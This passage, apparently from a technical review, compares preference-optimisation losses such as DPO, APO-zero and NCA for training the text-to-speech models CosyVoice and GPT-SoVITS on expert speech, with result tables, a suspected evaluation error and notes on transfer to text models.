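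DPO and WPO lost their gains under bridge training, and Vu and colleagues traced this to the second phase. On a common set of 1,000 utterances, the first phase lowered DPO's error rate from 3.91 to 3.19 per cent, slightly better than direct training, but the second raised it to 4.23 per cent. This increase of 1.04 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.50, and WPO's increase was almost the same. APO-zero and NCA stayed within 0.01 points of their first-phase results.

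Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting samples from an improved student may discourage what it has just learned. Keeping the same frozen model could add to this problem. Samples from the improved student start the second phase with positive average scores, because the student is now more likely than the frozen model to produce them. DPO has also lowered the scores of expert speech. The margin between expert speech and the samples therefore starts below zero, and DPO trains at more than its usual starting weight until expert speech scores higher. SPIN avoids this by replacing the frozen model each round, but doing so hurt DITTO, so it might not help here.

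Another design choice complicates the comparison between the two experts. Vu and colleagues multiplied every loss by an additional weight,

4s(1 − s),

where s is the typical probability of a token in the preferred utterance divided by that of a token in the student's own sample, capped at 1. The weight is zero whenever the student finds the preferred utterance at least as likely as its own sample. On average, CosyVoice gave Qwen3-TTS's speech a higher probability per token than its own samples, so direct training probably ignored most of those pairs. In a separate test, giving every pair the same weight worked as well or slightly better.

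### Results for GPT-SoVITS

GPT-SoVITS began with a much higher error rate on LibriTTS, which left more room for improvement.

| Expert and loss | LibriTTS errors: Direct | Bridge | SEED errors: Direct | Bridge | Expert speech: Direct | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.50 | – | 4.27 | – | 0 | – |
| Recordings, DPO | 18.12 | 9.50 | 5.25 | 4.87 | −0.685 | +0.102 |
| Recordings, WPO | 13.03 | 9.49 | 4.58 | 5.49 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
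| Recordings, APO-zero | 11.78 | 9.50 | 3.83 | 4.98 | +0.138 | +0.081 |
| Recordings, NCA | 9.71 | 9.50 | 3.97 | 4.65 | +0.018 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3-TTS, DPO | 7.54 | 7.01 | 4.46 | 4.64 | −0.033 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3-TTS, WPO | 7.59 | 7.46 | 4.77 | 4.35 | −0.027 | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-TTS, APO-zero | 6.73 | 6.76 | 4.00 | 4.70 | +0.235 | +0.152 |
| Qwen3-TTS, NCA | 7.20 | 7.08 | 4.52 | 4.14 | +0.014 | +0.011 |

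The LibriTTS figures for Bridge training on recordings, which appear to show it undoing all the damage, look like a mistake. All four Bridge models match the untrained student almost exactly in word errors, voice similarity (0.387) and predicted quality (3.767). On SEED, the same four models differ from the student and from each other. Four different losses are unlikely to produce nearly identical results on only one test, so the LibriTTS evaluation may have run the untrained student by accident. On SEED, Bridge training helped DPO and hurt the other three losses, and all four ended up worse than the untrained student.

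With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, all eight runs improved on LibriTTS, by 1.9 to 2.8 points, but only two improved on SEED. The training texts also came from LibriTTS, so the runs may have improved there partly by adapting to that material.

Across both students and both experts, direct training with NCA never raised the error rate by more than 0.25 points. APO-zero exceeded that once, with a rise of 2.3 points, and DPO did in four of eight cases, by up to 8.6. But with Qwen3-TTS as the expert, APO-zero beat NCA on both students and both tests, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. APO-zero is not a form of noise-contrastive estimation, so treating the two answers separately probably protects the student more than noise-contrastive estimation itself does. NCA is more conservative than APO-zero because its target is finite.

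These runs don't show whether a contrast was needed, because Vu and colleagues did not train either student by SFT on the same expert speech. APO-zero and NCA raise the probability of expert utterances, as SFT does, and some or all of their gains might come from that. SpeechAlign's SFT control is some evidence against this, but it used a different model and recordings that model had already seen.

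### Expert probability and clear speech

In the first experiment, the losses that raised the probability of the expert recordings also gave clearer speech. The other settings contradict this pattern, so expert probability is not a reliable sign that training is working.

With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, DPO lowered the probability of expert utterances in CosyVoice by 0.318 per token, nearly as much as with the recordings as the expert, but errors on LibriTTS fell from 3.87 to 3.27 per cent. Bridge training lowered the probability by half as much and made the speech worse. In GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero raised the probability of the recordings by 0.138 per token, but errors on LibriTTS rose from 9.50 to 11.78 per cent. Errors on SEED fell.

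Log-probability per token averages over every detail of one utterance, including background noise and the exact length of pauses. A student can pick up the expert's clear pronunciation while becoming less likely to reproduce these details, or learn the details and still mispronounce words. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found the same with text, where helpful and harmful training produced similar probability curves.

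Clearer speech can also score worse on other measures. Training CosyVoice with WPO on Qwen3-TTS's speech reduced errors and raised predicted quality, but it lowered voice similarity from 0.731 to 0.715, even though Qwen3-TTS matched the target voices better than CosyVoice did. The evaluation used no human listeners, so how much these trade-offs matter to people is unknown.

### From speech to text

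Likelihood displacement also occurs with text, and the collapse at a small β could happen to a text model trained for as many steps.

The benefits may transfer less well to written answers. In speech, the expert and the student say the same words, and a recogniser can check them against the text. A written reference answer usually makes different points from the model's own, and simply counting errors cannot establish which is better. Vu and colleagues also tested small students on English utterances of 4 to 10 seconds. Their confidence intervals for word errors cover only the CosyVoice runs with Qwen3-TTS and do not include variation between training runs.

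A result with text already gives one reason for doubt. APO-zero was among the safest losses here, but Llama got worse when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used that loss to train it to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers to its own.
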